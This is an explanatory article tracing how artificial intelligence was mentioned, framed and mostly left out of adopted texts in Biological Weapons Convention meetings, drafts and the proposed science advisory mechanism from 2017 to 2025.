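# Artificial intelligence in Biological Weapons Convention meetings and review conferences, 2017–2025

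## The Convention, its meetings and the kinds of AI discussed there

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the international treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The BWC binds 189 countries, known as states parties, and four more have signed but not ratified it. Delegates meet in Geneva every year, and between 2017 and 2025 they discussed artificial intelligence in several different senses.

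### What the treaty bans

The central rule is in Article I, which the National Academies reprint. Each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A second clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not mention use, but review conferences have held that use violates the ban because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains.

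Under the Convention, whether biological material is lawful depends on its purpose and on whether its type and amount fit that purpose, not on a list of forbidden technologies. A vaccine laboratory can lawfully hold a flask of anthrax bacteria that would be unlawful in a weapons programme. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on BWC meetings, described it in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) as the concept underpinning the Convention, and added that diplomats rarely mention it directly.

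The criterion covers AI-assisted work without naming it. Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a state that used a computer model to design a toxin for a weapon would break the rule. In 1986, states parties reaffirmed that Article I applies to developments in genetic engineering. At the Eighth Review Conference in 2016, as the British minister Alan Duncan (2017) reported to Parliament, they agreed that the prohibitions extend to the life sciences and other relevant fields of science. Those fields can include computer science.

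Article I covers agents, weapons and equipment. It does not ban software as such, and most software that could help a weapons maker also has peaceful uses. The treaty binds states rather than companies or individuals. A private person who asked a chatbot for help in making a pathogen more dangerous would be subject to national law, which Article IV requires each state to put in place.

The BWC has no verification system, meaning no inspectors and no agreed procedure for checking that states comply. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. A state that suspects another of a breach can consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. States parties also exchange annual declarations about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, and 108 of them had filed one by 12 September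 2025.

That figure comes from *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's only standing staff. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the BWC has no international organisation to implement it. The Unit had three posts until the Ninth Review Conference added a fourth, for 2023 to 2027 only. Its main work is administrative: running meetings, collecting declarations and helping new members join.

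All this affected how AI got into the record. The chemical weapons organisation has a scientific advisory board that publishes reports. The BWC had nothing comparable in these years, although states have been negotiating a science and technology mechanism. A new technology therefore appeared in the papers when a state, a chair, an invited expert or the Unit happened to raise it. Article XII requires review conferences to take new scientific developments into account, but they meet only about every five years.

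### The meetings in order

The Eighth Review Conference ended on 25 November 2016 without agreeing on a programme of work. *The 2017 Meeting of States Parties* (2017), from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), which publishes Guthrie's reports, gives this failure as the reason for that year's Meeting of States Parties, the yearly December gathering of all member states. The United Nations' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017) records that the meeting agreed on a programme of five Meetings of Experts a year from 2018 to 2020, numbered MX1 to MX5. MX2 had two days for science and technology, so it is the first place to look for AI in that period.

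The third MX2 was part of the 2020 programme, but COVID-19 delayed it by a year. BWPP's *MX2 on scientific and technological developments* (2021) dates it to 1–2 September 2021. The Ninth Review Conference then created a Working Group, open to all states parties, to propose ways of strengthening the Convention. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists science and technology among the seven topics assigned to the group.

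| Meeting | Dates | Place of science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth Review Conference | Ended 25 November 2016 | Part of the general review |
| Meeting of States Parties | 4–8 December 2017 | Created MX2 |
| MX2, 2018 | August 2018 | Two days, with genome editing as the special topic |
| MX2, 2019 | 31 July and 2 August 2019 | Two days |
| MX2, "2020" | 1–2 September 2021 | Two days |
| Ninth Review Conference | 28 November–16 December 2022 | Part of the general review |
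| Working Group, 1st session | 15–16 March 2023 | None; organisational matters only |
| 2nd session | 7–18 August 2023 | One of three topics |
| 3rd session | 4–8 December 2023 | Not among the topics |
| 4th session | 19–23 August 2024 | Talks on the proposed mechanism |
| 5th session | 2–13 December 2024 | Discussed along with every other topic |
| 6th session | 11–22 August 2025 | Two scheduled days |
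| 7th session | 8–12 December 2025 | Part of a draft decision on the whole package |

The annual Meetings of States Parties continued alongside the Working Group but add little here. Those of 2023 and 2024 could not hold substantive discussions, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The Ninth Review Conference had urged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025, if possible. It did not, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) records that the seventh session closed with only a procedural report. The eighth and ninth sessions followed in February and August 2026. The tenth is due from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027.

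### What each kind of document can prove

These meetings leave behind very different sorts of paper, and a mention of AI is worth more in some than in others.

Adopted text ranks highest. States parties adopt it by consensus, so it goes through only if none of them objects. A sentence on AI in such a text would show that every government taking part could accept the wording. The absence of one shows much less, because a single objection keeps a sentence out however many delegations want it in. At MX2 in 2019, for example, Russia proposed adding to the meeting's report that participants had favoured a scientific advisory committee, an idea Russia had put forward in 2016. Others objected, and Russia withdrew the amendment, as Guthrie recorded in BWPP's *The 2019 Meetings of Experts* (2019). The adopted version, the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments*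 (2019), lists who spoke on each item and then notes that "various views were expressed". A report written this way might not mention AI even if a delegate had discussed it at length.

In 2019 the chair of MX2 wrote a summary of the discussion and attached it to the report, and the meeting noted that this paper "had not been agreed and had no status". The chair also chose not to repeat which delegations had spoken on which subjects. A chair's summary of this kind is decent evidence that a subject came up and that the chair thought it worth including, but poor evidence of who raised it or how many agreed.

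The negotiating drafts that the Working Group's chair circulates belong at the same level. In the recent drafts, green highlighting marks passages that delegations have agreed, and square brackets mark proposals still in dispute. Even the green passages are provisional, because delegations accept them on the assumption that the whole document will be adopted. If it isn't, as CBW Events points out, they have no obligation to stand by the parts they agreed.

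A working paper is a document that one or more states submit under their own name, and it binds nobody else. A chair's paper is a better guide to what the whole meeting discussed, but a working paper is a better source for which governments raised AI and in what words, because its wording and date belong to a named sponsor. However, few states write working papers. The 96 delegations at MX2 in 2019 introduced six, which came from eight countries.

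Guthrie's daily reports, which go back to 2006, are the main record of what people said aloud at the meetings. They are often the only written account of a debate, but they paraphrase, and Guthrie called one of them "a selective snapshot". For the 2019 session on biology and cyber technology, he merged points from three presenters and their audience into a single account, so a remark about using machine learning to defend against machine learning cannot be attributed to anyone with certainty. Other passages are his own commentary. In August 2025 he used AI to illustrate why identifying a new technology is not enough without working out its implications, but he was setting the scene before the debate, so the example is not evidence of any delegation's views. Remarks by invited experts need similar care, because the experts speak as guests of the meeting and do not commit any state to a position.

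Side events, which governments, universities and institutes hold over breakfast or lunch outside the formal proceedings, rank last. There were eight during the two days of MX2 in 2019. A side event on AI shows only that its host was interested in AI, but it may be the earliest sign of interest in a subject because nobody else has to agree to it.

### Three kinds of software, five framings

"AI" in these documents can stand for at least three kinds of software.

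Bioinformatics software analyses existing biological data. For example, after a laboratory sequences the DNA in a sample, the software pieces the fragments together and compares the result with a database to find the closest known organism. Much of this work is statistics and text matching, and some uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. The field is decades older than the current excitement about AI.

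Biological design models generate new protein or DNA sequences. Developers train them on large collections of existing sequences so that they capture which arrangements tend to occur in nature and tend to work. A user sets a target, such as a protein that will stick to a particular virus, and gets back candidate sequences. Someone still has to have the molecules made and tested, and many will fail. Analysis and design overlap somewhat. For example, designers routinely check their proposals with AlphaFold, an analytical tool from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

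General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. They are not built specifically for biology, but their training text includes a great deal of it, and they can explain a method or suggest why an experiment went wrong. The security worry about design models is that they might help a specialist make something more dangerous than what occurs in nature, while the worry about chatbots is that they might help people who are not specialists. Newer systems also work as agents that carry out long tasks and run other programs, which can include design models, so a single system can raise both worries.

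The passages on AI in the BWC record fall into five framings. The sample sentences are invented.

- Bioinformatics framing: AI or computing is a way to analyse biological data. "Faster algorithms now let laboratories compare thousands of viral genomes in a day."
- Convergence framing: AI is one item in a list of technologies merging with biology. "Gene editing, robotics, nanotechnology and AI are coming together in ways that deserve attention."
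- Design-tool framing: models trained on biological data propose new proteins, genes or organisms. "Such a model could suggest toxins that do not exist in nature."
- Language-model framing: general-purpose chatbots or agents could give people knowledge or guidance. "A chatbot could talk an untrained person through work that once needed an experienced colleague."
- Treaty-tool framing: AI serves the Convention itself. "States parties could use AI to spot unusual outbreaks and to compare annual declarations."

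A passage can fall under more than one category. A paper warning that AI and automation are transforming biology and that chatbots may spread dangerous knowledge would count under both convergence and language models. Counting it under both helps show whether talk of chatbots replaced the older language or was added to it. Some wording can't be sorted, because "generative AI" with no further detail could mean a protein design model or a chatbot, and "AI" alone could mean nearly anything.

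OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the Ninth Review Conference opened, so delegations had prepared for the conference before it was available. All three MX2 meetings had already taken place by then, and every Working Group session came later.

Two things complicate this comparison. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, so a delegate at the 2021 meeting could have raised the technology. The meetings also changed format at almost the same time as language models became famous. MX2 gave experts two days a year to discuss scientific developments themselves. The Working Group has spent much of its science and technology time on how a future advisory mechanism should be run, which leaves less time to discuss any particular technology, including chatbots.

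## Texts adopted by consensus

The main texts that states parties adopted by consensus between 2017 and 2025 do not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning, bioinformatics or computation. This holds for the 2017 mandate of MX2, the decisions of the Ninth Review Conference and the reports of the annual meetings in 2019 and 2025. Where these texts deal with science, they mostly refer to "scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", a phrase broad enough to cover AI. The only technology they single out is genome editing.

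How much this shows about governments' interest in AI depends on how each text came about and what else delegations left out or deleted.

### The 2017 mandate

After the failure of 2016, the treaty's three depositary governments (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) worked hard to get a work programme agreed in December 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *Experts Debate Biological Weapons Challenges*. Delegations disagreed over whether to set up open-ended working groups or return to Meetings of Experts. They settled on Meetings of Experts that "would be open-ended". BWPP's *The Conclusion of the MSP, an Agreed Work Programme and Some Reflections* (2017) describes this wording as a sign of compromise.

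The United Nations report of that meeting contains the mandate. It gave MX2 five subjects:

- a general review of scientific developments, their benefits and their risks, "with a particular attention to positive implications"
- the assessment and management of biological risks
- a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, and biosecurity education
- genome editing, in 2018 only
- any other developments relevant to the Convention or to bodies such as the World Health Organization

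Delegates could discuss AI under the first or last subject. Outside those two subjects, the closest the programme for the five annual meetings comes to mentioning computing is a reference to databases for matching offers of help with requests.

This is the most informative omission of AI in these texts, because states parties did agree to name a technology and chose genome editing. Either no state proposed AI or at least one would not accept it. The choice covered only one year, however, and the mandate left the subject open for 2019 and 2020.

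The mandate also set out how text about any technology could reach a Review Conference. Each Meeting of Experts had to adopt a factual report, including possible outcomes. The December meeting would then consider those reports, and the Ninth Review Conference would decide what to do with the results. Every step required consensus, so any government could block text at each of the three stages.

### Three years of expert meetings

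The Biological Weapons Convention's *Provisional agenda for the Meeting of Experts* (2018) follows the mandate closely and lists genome editing as item 7 and other developments as item 8. When MX2 met on 9 and 10 August 2018, Switzerland, Australia, the United Kingdom and Iran gave presentations on genome editing. BWPP recorded that the meeting adopted its report after some oral amendments.

Lentzos summarised that report in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, a review of the year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to the summary, the meeting considered genome editing in depth, "along with other relevant scientific and technological developments", which the summary does not list.

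After long negotiations in December, the annual meeting's report had one line on all five expert meetings: "No consensus was reached on the deliberations including any possible outcomes". Lentzos quotes Guthrie, who watched the late-night talks, as saying that the Iranian delegation was responsible and that it visibly frustrated countries that often side with Iran, including China and Russia.

Genome editing had its own agenda item and presentations from four governments, but the December text still contained no substantive sentence about it. AI, which came up under "any other" developments, had no better prospect of being covered.

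The 2019 agenda had no item on a particular technology. The Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) ends its account of each of the four substantive items with the words "Various views were expressed". Under the item for other developments, Eleonore Pauwels of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, spoke as a guest of the meeting, and fourteen states parties joined the discussion that followed. The report does not give the subject of the talk. The only technology named in the agreed part is genome editing, which appears because the report reprints the 2017 mandate. Anything more specific is in the chair's annex.

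The formula lets a meeting finish on time because the text leaves out disputed remarks, so delegations do not have to argue over how to phrase them.

In December 2019 the annual meeting repeated the previous year's sentence. The Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the 2019 Meeting of States Parties* (2019) adds that the meeting "noted the value of the work" of the experts, but does not describe that work.

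MX2 met for the third and last time in September 2021, under the same mandate. UNODA (2022) lists a concept note and chart by its chair as a working paper from Japan to the Ninth Review Conference. The conference wrote in its Final Document that it "regrets that no consensus was reached on the deliberations" of the expert meetings. MX2 had met for six days over three years, and states parties had not agreed on any findings about any technology.

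### The Ninth Review Conference

A Review Conference normally produces a procedural report, a declaration that goes through the treaty article by article, and decisions about future work. States parties use the declaration to record shared readings of the treaty, such as their 1986 statement on genetic engineering. A sentence applying Article I to AI would most naturally have gone in this declaration.

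Delegations worked on the declaration in the Committee of the Whole, which met eleven times between 30 November and 12 December 2022. Its chair issued a first compilation of proposals as of 3 December, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee could not agree on the combined version that followed.

Negotiators then worked mainly from drafts by the conference president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy. On the second-last day, Bencini told delegates that it was too late for new proposals and repeated the criteria for choosing between amendments, according to BWPP's *A revised draft final document and late-night consultations* (2022). Bencini would keep changes that nobody opposed and try to merge similar ones. Where somebody objected, the text would revert to wording from an earlier consensus.

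This last rule favours old vocabulary, because an objection can block a new sentence about a new technology but not a phrase that an earlier conference adopted. Lentzos had complained in the 2018 review that consensus wording in the Convention is often just reused from previous final documents.

The provisions on reviewing science, meanwhile, shrank over the last week.

| Version | Circulated | Arrangement for reviewing science | New posts in the Implementation Support Unit |
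|---|---|---|---|
| First draft on future work | Sunday 11 December | Hybrid advisory process, in some detail | Four |
| CRP.2 | Night of Tuesday 13 December | "Scientific Advisory Board", with many details gone | Two, one of them a Science Officer |
| CRP.2/Rev.1 | Thursday 15 December | "Scientific Advisory Group" with a smaller "Scientific Reporting Committee" | Two, one of them a Science Officer |
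| Final Document | Adopted Friday 16 December | An unnamed mechanism, for the Working Group to design | One, with no stated tasks |

"Hybrid" meant that experts from every state party could take part in an open body, while a smaller panel did some of the work. BWPP's *A new draft final document but echoes of the last Review Conference* (2022) reported that most speakers in Wednesday's debate supported the package, although several found the structure of the science review confusing now that details had been removed. Late in the day, Iran rejected most of the substance on future work. Asked afterwards why, its delegation immediately cited unilateral coercive measures, meaning sanctions.

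On Thursday evening, delegates cut the section on the Scientific Advisory Group but left the parallel section on peaceful cooperation mostly intact. A much smaller group continued working after 11 pm. The final version, released on Friday, included neither advisory body.

The whole declaration, 108 paragraphs in the latest draft, was dropped the same day. Bencini asked whether delegations could accept it, and the room stayed silent for many minutes until Russia indicated that it could not, according to CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie wrote that it was hard to see where delegations could have found common ground on Article VI, which covers complaints to the Security Council, after Russia's allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

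If the declaration contained a sentence on AI, it was lost with the text around it, quite possibly over a dispute unrelated to AI. Guthrie's accounts of the drafts do not point to such a sentence. CBW Events lists the losses as the substantive text on science review and peaceful cooperation, a database for helping states under attack, an endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines (a basis for scientists' codes of conduct that China and Pakistan had put forward) and any reference to gender, but does not list AI. However, Guthrie was summarizing a long text in a few lines and could easily have left out a passing mention of AI. Any lost wording would be in the president's drafts or the committee's compilations of proposals, which the UN keeps among the conference documents.

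Many delegations spoke in favour of including gender, but no reference to it survived in the adopted text. Guthrie called the process "consensus by deletion", combined with "consensus by deferral" because the conference passed the hard decisions on to the new Working Group. Since a subject with wide support could still be left out, the absence of AI does not show that it lacked support.

The adopted decisions on science are short. In paragraph 8 the conference sets up the Working Group and gives it seven topics:

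- cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which deals with help for a state endangered by a breach of the treaty
- organisation, institutions and finance

The group may propose legally binding measures. Any measures it proposes should support scientific research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". This condition would apply to any measure on AI.

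In paragraph 19, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" that would review scientific developments and advise states parties, and it asks the Working Group for recommendations. The verb "develop" has no object in the original, and paragraph 18, on peaceful cooperation, has the same construction. The conference does not decide who the mechanism's members would be, how it would choose its subjects or which fields it would cover. The decisions name no technology and no longer mention genome editing. None of the 65 national working papers has AI or computing in its title, though titles do not reliably show what a paper covers.

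In August 2026 Bencini recalled, in a United Nations transcript, that delegations had come close to establishing the mechanisms in 2022 but were not ready. Had they agreed, a science officer and an advisory group might have been at work while chatbots were spreading, because planning can start as soon as a Review Conference takes a decision. The 2022 document also contains no sentence on AI that future negotiators could cite when somebody objects to a new one.

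### Procedural reports since 2023

The Working Group's sessions have produced very little agreed text. According to CBW Events, the report of the seventh session, in December 2025, was uncontroversial because it recorded only basic facts, such as that the session had met and which documents it had received, including four working papers. The ninth session, in August 2026, adopted another brief procedural report modelled on earlier ones, according to the same source. Such a report could mention AI in the title of a listed paper, but that wording would be the sponsor's own.

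Discussion in the room can differ considerably from the adopted texts. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened that August session with AI, pointing to recent reports of its use to design viruses not previously seen in nature and warning that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges", as CBW Events reported. The remark combines the design-tool and convergence framings, but a procedural report would not include it.

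Any more substantial text on AI must still pass two stages. The Working Group must adopt its final report by consensus, and either the Tenth Review Conference or a Special Conference must then decide what to do with it. In December 2025, CBW Events expected delegations to reopen the text at that conference, so wording on AI that the group had accepted could still be removed.

The Meetings of States Parties have been stalled since 2023 by a dispute over who may take part. Each meeting has to adopt rules of procedure, usually by reusing those of the last Review Conference, as the 2017 and 2019 meetings did on their first day. Among other things, the rules cover how those without a vote participate: countries that have signed but not ratified, non-members such as Israel, international organisations and non-governmental groups. Russia has objected to how observers might participate. Its objection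 is enough to block the rules, and the meeting cannot hold a substantive debate without them.

The Ninth Review Conference had set aside three days a year for the Meeting of States Parties. The Biological Weapons Convention's *Draft report of the 2024 Meeting of States Parties* (2024) gives only one date, 16 December. In 2025 the chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the opening for consultations that were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90. The meeting resumed with an announcement that it would be entirely procedural, and it closed the same day. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported the Russian position. South Africa, speaking for the African states parties, warned that the lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the Convention.

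The wording of the reports reflects the dispute. In the 2019 report, international organisations "were granted observer status". The Biological Weapons Convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), which the meeting adopted with spoken amendments, records only that the European Union, the World Health Organization and four others "applied for observer status". It also records that the meeting could not agree on its programme of work or its rules, and it sets the dates for 2026.

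It also lists 44 working papers by sponsor, without titles. Delegations submitted their general debate statements in writing instead of reading them out, so the list does not show which governments wrote about AI. On the day of the meeting, the United States hosted a side event on its proposal to use AI in verifying compliance with the Convention, and a US under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, attended. The report that states parties adopted that afternoon does not mention the event.

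## Chairs' summaries and negotiating drafts

A paper by Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, the chair of MX2, mentions AI by name and is attached to the meeting's 2019 report. In 2025, the chair of the Working Group circulated a 33-page draft of the group's final report that does not mention AI. The draft was harder to write because its wording had to be acceptable to 189 governments. Neither paper mentions chatbots or language models.

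### The 2019 summary

Nikolaichik's summary is an annex to the Biological Weapons Convention's 2019 report. Under agenda item 4, the general review of science, it lists synthetic biology, genome editing, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and metabolic engineering (altering a cell's chemistry so that it makes a useful substance). It also lists technologies that might reduce the danger from severe pandemics, such as widespread genetic sequencing, diagnostic tests that work without living cells and 3D printing of chemicals. Neither list includes AI, and the summary does not mention the bioinformatics software that widespread sequencing depends on.

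AI appears under item 7, which covers "any other" developments. Nikolaichik wrote that the meeting had discussed the implications of "the convergence between cyber technologies, artificial intelligence and biotechnologies" and noted its huge impact on fields such as health, medicine, industry and agriculture.

This passage relies almost entirely on the convergence framing. It presents AI as one of three merging fields, and the summary does not describe what an AI system might do in a laboratory or for a weapons maker. The next paragraph covers the risk of misuse and the need for cyber and biosecurity experts to work together more closely. It also says that all states parties should share the benefits and that nobody should restrict the exchange of knowledge and equipment. Elsewhere in the summary, states make the same point about technology transfer to developing countries in general, so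 the chair's record linked AI to an old Article X argument from the start.

The summary does not attribute the remark on AI to anyone. Eleonore Pauwels, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the World Health Organization gave presentations under item 7. Nobody introduced a working paper under that item, so Nikolaichik was probably drawing on speeches and slides.

Only one sentence is about AI, while four of the six paragraphs on item 4 are about how the Convention should organise its scientific reviews, including who would take part, what they would cost and how the reviewers would report. Many delegations wanted a regular process, but some questioned the need for one, and several insisted on weighing any proposal against progress in other areas. The Working Group later faced all of these disagreements.

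The summary shows that participants discussed AI at MX2 more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers only one year, so it cannot show whether interest in AI rose or fell between 2018 and 2021.

### The argument over naming technologies

The Working Group took longer to produce anything comparable. In May 2025 its chair, Frederico Meyer, sent delegations an "elements paper" based on the first five sessions. On 28 July he followed it with a "rolling text", a draft that a chair keeps revising as talks go on. The United Nations lists it as conference room paper BWC/WG/6/CRP.1. Meyer described it as a tool rather than an outcome in itself.

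According to CBW Events, the science section of the rolling text dealt with ways of governing research, such as codes of conduct, guidelines and regulations, and with techniques for anticipating new developments. Some paragraphs also referred to particular technologies, but Guthrie's report does not name them, so it is unclear whether AI was among them.

Delegates discussed the section on 13 and 14 August 2025. Most supported it at least in principle, but some warned against being too specific, because scientific advances would raise new concerns after a Review Conference or a Special Conference adopted the text. Several delegates said the text should be "technology-agnostic" so that it would not become outdated.

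Guthrie did not record which delegations took this view, and he reported no speech defending the specific references. He added a note supporting general wording. Many analysts believe that the Convention has covered all of the life sciences for five decades because its definitions do not single out any technology.

That argument works well for the ban but less well for a text about monitoring science. A ban should be broad so that a state cannot escape it by using a method the drafters had never heard of. Monitoring needs specific targets, because an official whose government has promised to watch "emerging technologies" still has to decide which ones to watch and whom to hire. Under the 2017 mandate, genome editing got its own time because it was named, while AI had to share the item for everything else.

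Named technologies date quickly, and a reader may take a short list for a complete one. Delegations must also agree on each name by consensus. A text could mention AI only as an example, but delegations have been wary of lists in general. In February 2026 they argued over whether to list the organisations, such as the World Health Organization, with which a future science body might work. Some pointed out that no such list could be exhaustive, and the paragraph stayed unresolved, CBW Events reported. At the same session, delegations also failed to settle whether to list past proposals on confidence-building. Resistance to naming technologies therefore need not reflect any particular view of AI.

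If the Convention had a working science mechanism, a conference could adopt broad wording and let specialists choose topics such as AI to examine each year. Because it has none, whether AI is discussed under such wording depends on a government deciding to write a paper about it.

### What became of the wording

Meyer's next version was the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October. Its measures on science name no particular technology. The phrase "emerging and converging technologies" replaces the specific references that delegates had discussed in August. Some had wanted technology-agnostic text like this, though that may not have been Meyer's reason for the change.

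This is a thin version of the convergence framing. In 2019 Nikolaichik at least wrote down which fields were converging. The October draft leaves that to the reader, although several of its provisions could cover AI:

- Governments would keep "continuous vigilance" over such technologies and share their experience in working papers and presentations.
- They would make voluntary use of foresight and horizon-scanning (organised ways of spotting developments early) to get warning of technologies open to misuse.
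- They would consider national circumstances and relevant international instruments when developing measures against the intentional misuse of biology arising from these technologies.
- The Implementation Support Unit would seek the views of scientific experts from all regions and could organise panels.
- A separate working group on compliance and verification would consider scientific developments that might make verification more effective or make new measures possible.

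The provision on national measures is the most relevant to concerns about chatbots and biological design models, because Article IV already leaves misuse by private actors to national law. The verification provision could cover the use of AI to check compliance with the treaty. Nearly all the science measures are voluntary, however, and a government could carry them out without considering AI.

Meyer cut the draft to 29 pages and circulated it on 1 December 2025, a week before the seventh session. Guthrie reported in CBW Events that some delegates were frustrated that their text was missing. Meyer told them he had consulted the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats who help to run each topic. Several of the Friends then exchanged glances, which suggested to Guthrie that the process could have been more transparent. Guthrie wrote that the cuts included all the draft's paragraphs on transparency,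 but he did not list what Meyer had removed from the science measures.

The talks that week produced two disputes over science. The United States, which had supported endorsing the Tianjin Guidelines in 2022, now refused to endorse them in a paragraph that mentioned no other guidelines. Iran argued that any biological development with a significant chemical element should fall outside the BWC and under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Guthrie objected that if states applied the same reasoning under the Chemical Weapons Convention, work spanning both fields would escape both treaties. Iran's argument concerned chemistry rather than computing, but it shows that a delegation can use the convergence of scientific fields to narrow the BWC's scope as well as to widen it.

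Guthrie's reports of the session do not mention any proposal to add AI to the text. A brief suggestion could have gone unrecorded, but he noted that delegates kept repeating ideas the chair had left out, usually without success. The chair had also adopted Canada's suggestion that an amendment from one delegation would fail unless another supported it. A government that wanted AI in the draft would have needed at least one other delegation's support, and then everyone else's acceptance.

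The revision of 12 December was again 33 pages long, with about half of the text agreed. Further versions followed in 2026, with agreed text highlighted in green and text agreed only in informal consultations in yellow.

| Version | Date | Progress | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text | 28 July 2025 | Discussed in general terms | Some references to particular technologies; nothing on the mechanism |
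| Draft final report | 1 October 2025 | Chair's proposal | "Emerging and converging technologies"; full design of the mechanism |
| WG/7/CRP.1 | 1 December 2025 | Delegates reached page 21 of 29 | Shorter draft, with the mechanism in Annex III |
| WG/7/CRP.1/Rev.1 | 12 December 2025 | About half agreed | Annex III still awaiting its first reading |
| WG/8/CRP.1/Rev.3 | 13 February 2026 | About 75% green or yellow | Size of the expert committee agreed |
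| WG/9/CRP.1/Rev.7 | 27 August 2026 | 93.5% green or yellow | Choice of topics and committee membership agreed |

At the August 2026 session, Meyer introduced Rev.4 of the draft, dated 19 August, according to a United Nations transcript. Two more versions followed before the session closed on the 21st. The Implementation Support Unit then sent out Rev.7 with all the session's edits.

CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes the remaining disputes, none of which concerns wording on AI. Adding such wording at this stage would be hard. In December 2025, Meyer refused to let Germany amend a passage that delegations had already accepted, even though Germany by then had support from others.

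### How the science mechanism would work

The 2022 Review Conference left the design of a science mechanism to the Working Group. The October 2025 draft contains a complete version, called the Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. It would have two permanent bodies and would monitor scientific developments and advise states parties, with no power to decide policy.

Every state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year to make a first assessment of the topics before it. The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 experts, would take that assessment, consider the same topics over two three-day meetings, and report its findings and recommendations to the annual Meeting of States Parties. States parties could also set up a temporary working group of no more than 15 people to study a narrow question in more depth.

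This hybrid grew out of an old disagreement between delegations that wanted a small panel and those that wanted a body open to all. A meeting of up to 189 experts will struggle to write anything precise, while a panel of 25 leaves most countries out. CBW Events reported that by August 2025, most delegates who expressed a preference were happy with the combination because it included the part they wanted, even if they had to accept the other part too.

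Choosing the 25 members proved harder. For the comparable boards under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear ban treaty, a senior official selects members from government nominations after consultations, but the BWC has no such official. In August 2025 Meyer suggested giving the task to the president of the Review Conference, and nobody spoke against this. Under the October draft, the conference itself would appoint the members after consultations. They would serve as independent experts, and the selection would aim for a wide range of scientific fields, fair geographical distribution and gender balance.

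The February 2026 session settled on "up to 25" members but not on how to appoint them. CBW Events reported growing support for having the mechanism's chair compile a list from the nominations, which the Review Conference would then adopt as a package. Guthrie pointed out that the first round would need a special arrangement, because if only a Review Conference can create the mechanism, there is no chair beforehand to compile the list. Delegations also disagreed about vacancies. Many preferred to let the mechanism's chair choose replacements, because letting a government replace its own expert would make that person look like a government representative. The United States wanted to remove the references to geographical and gender representation.

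Both bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Scientists can use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, but in diplomatic practice it means that nobody objects. If the mechanism followed diplomatic practice without recording minority views, one expert could keep a finding on AI out of a report. In February, many of the delegates calling for consensus accepted that a report could set out the competing opinions. Others worried that detailed reporting rules would hinder the experts.

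The October draft is inconsistent on staffing. Annex III would give the Implementation Support Unit three new posts dedicated to the science mechanism. Annex I also provides for three new posts, but these would serve both new mechanisms and perform other tasks. By February, delegations had agreed on the paragraph expanding the Unit but left the numbers blank.

### How AI could reach its agenda

The mechanism's remit is wide enough to include AI. It covers scientific and technological developments, not only in biology, that could pose a significant risk to the Convention or bring it significant benefits. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records that scientists who rehearsed such a mechanism in Trieste in February 2024 took AI as their subject. A real mechanism would need several decisions before it could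 take up AI.

Under the October draft by the BWC Working Group, a Review Conference or Special Conference would choose broad themes by consensus. States parties or the mechanism itself could then propose specific topics, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could assign topics that fell within the theme. AI would fit easily under a theme such as "new tools in the life sciences", but a study of chatbots would be hard to justify if the theme were livestock disease.

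The annual meeting is a weak point in the process because it is unlikely to assign a topic while the dispute over observers lasts. In February 2026, delegations still disagreed about what the annual meeting should be allowed to decide. They also disagreed about the words "by consensus" in the passage on themes, because some thought the Working Group should not tell a Review Conference how to make decisions.

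Another possibility is a temporary working group on AI, which the Reporting Committee could recommend and the mechanism's chair could propose to governments in writing. It would go ahead if no state party objected and enough money came in. This could be quick, since delegations have agreed on 60 days' notice before such a group meets, and its members could shorten that for an urgent question. But in February some delegations wanted only a Review Conference to be able to create these groups, which could mean waiting up to five years.

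Before each Review Conference, the mechanism would prepare a broad study of what scientific developments mean for the Convention. This duty has attracted little attention, but it is probably the surest way for AI to be considered, because AI would be difficult to leave out of the study even if nobody assigned it as a topic.

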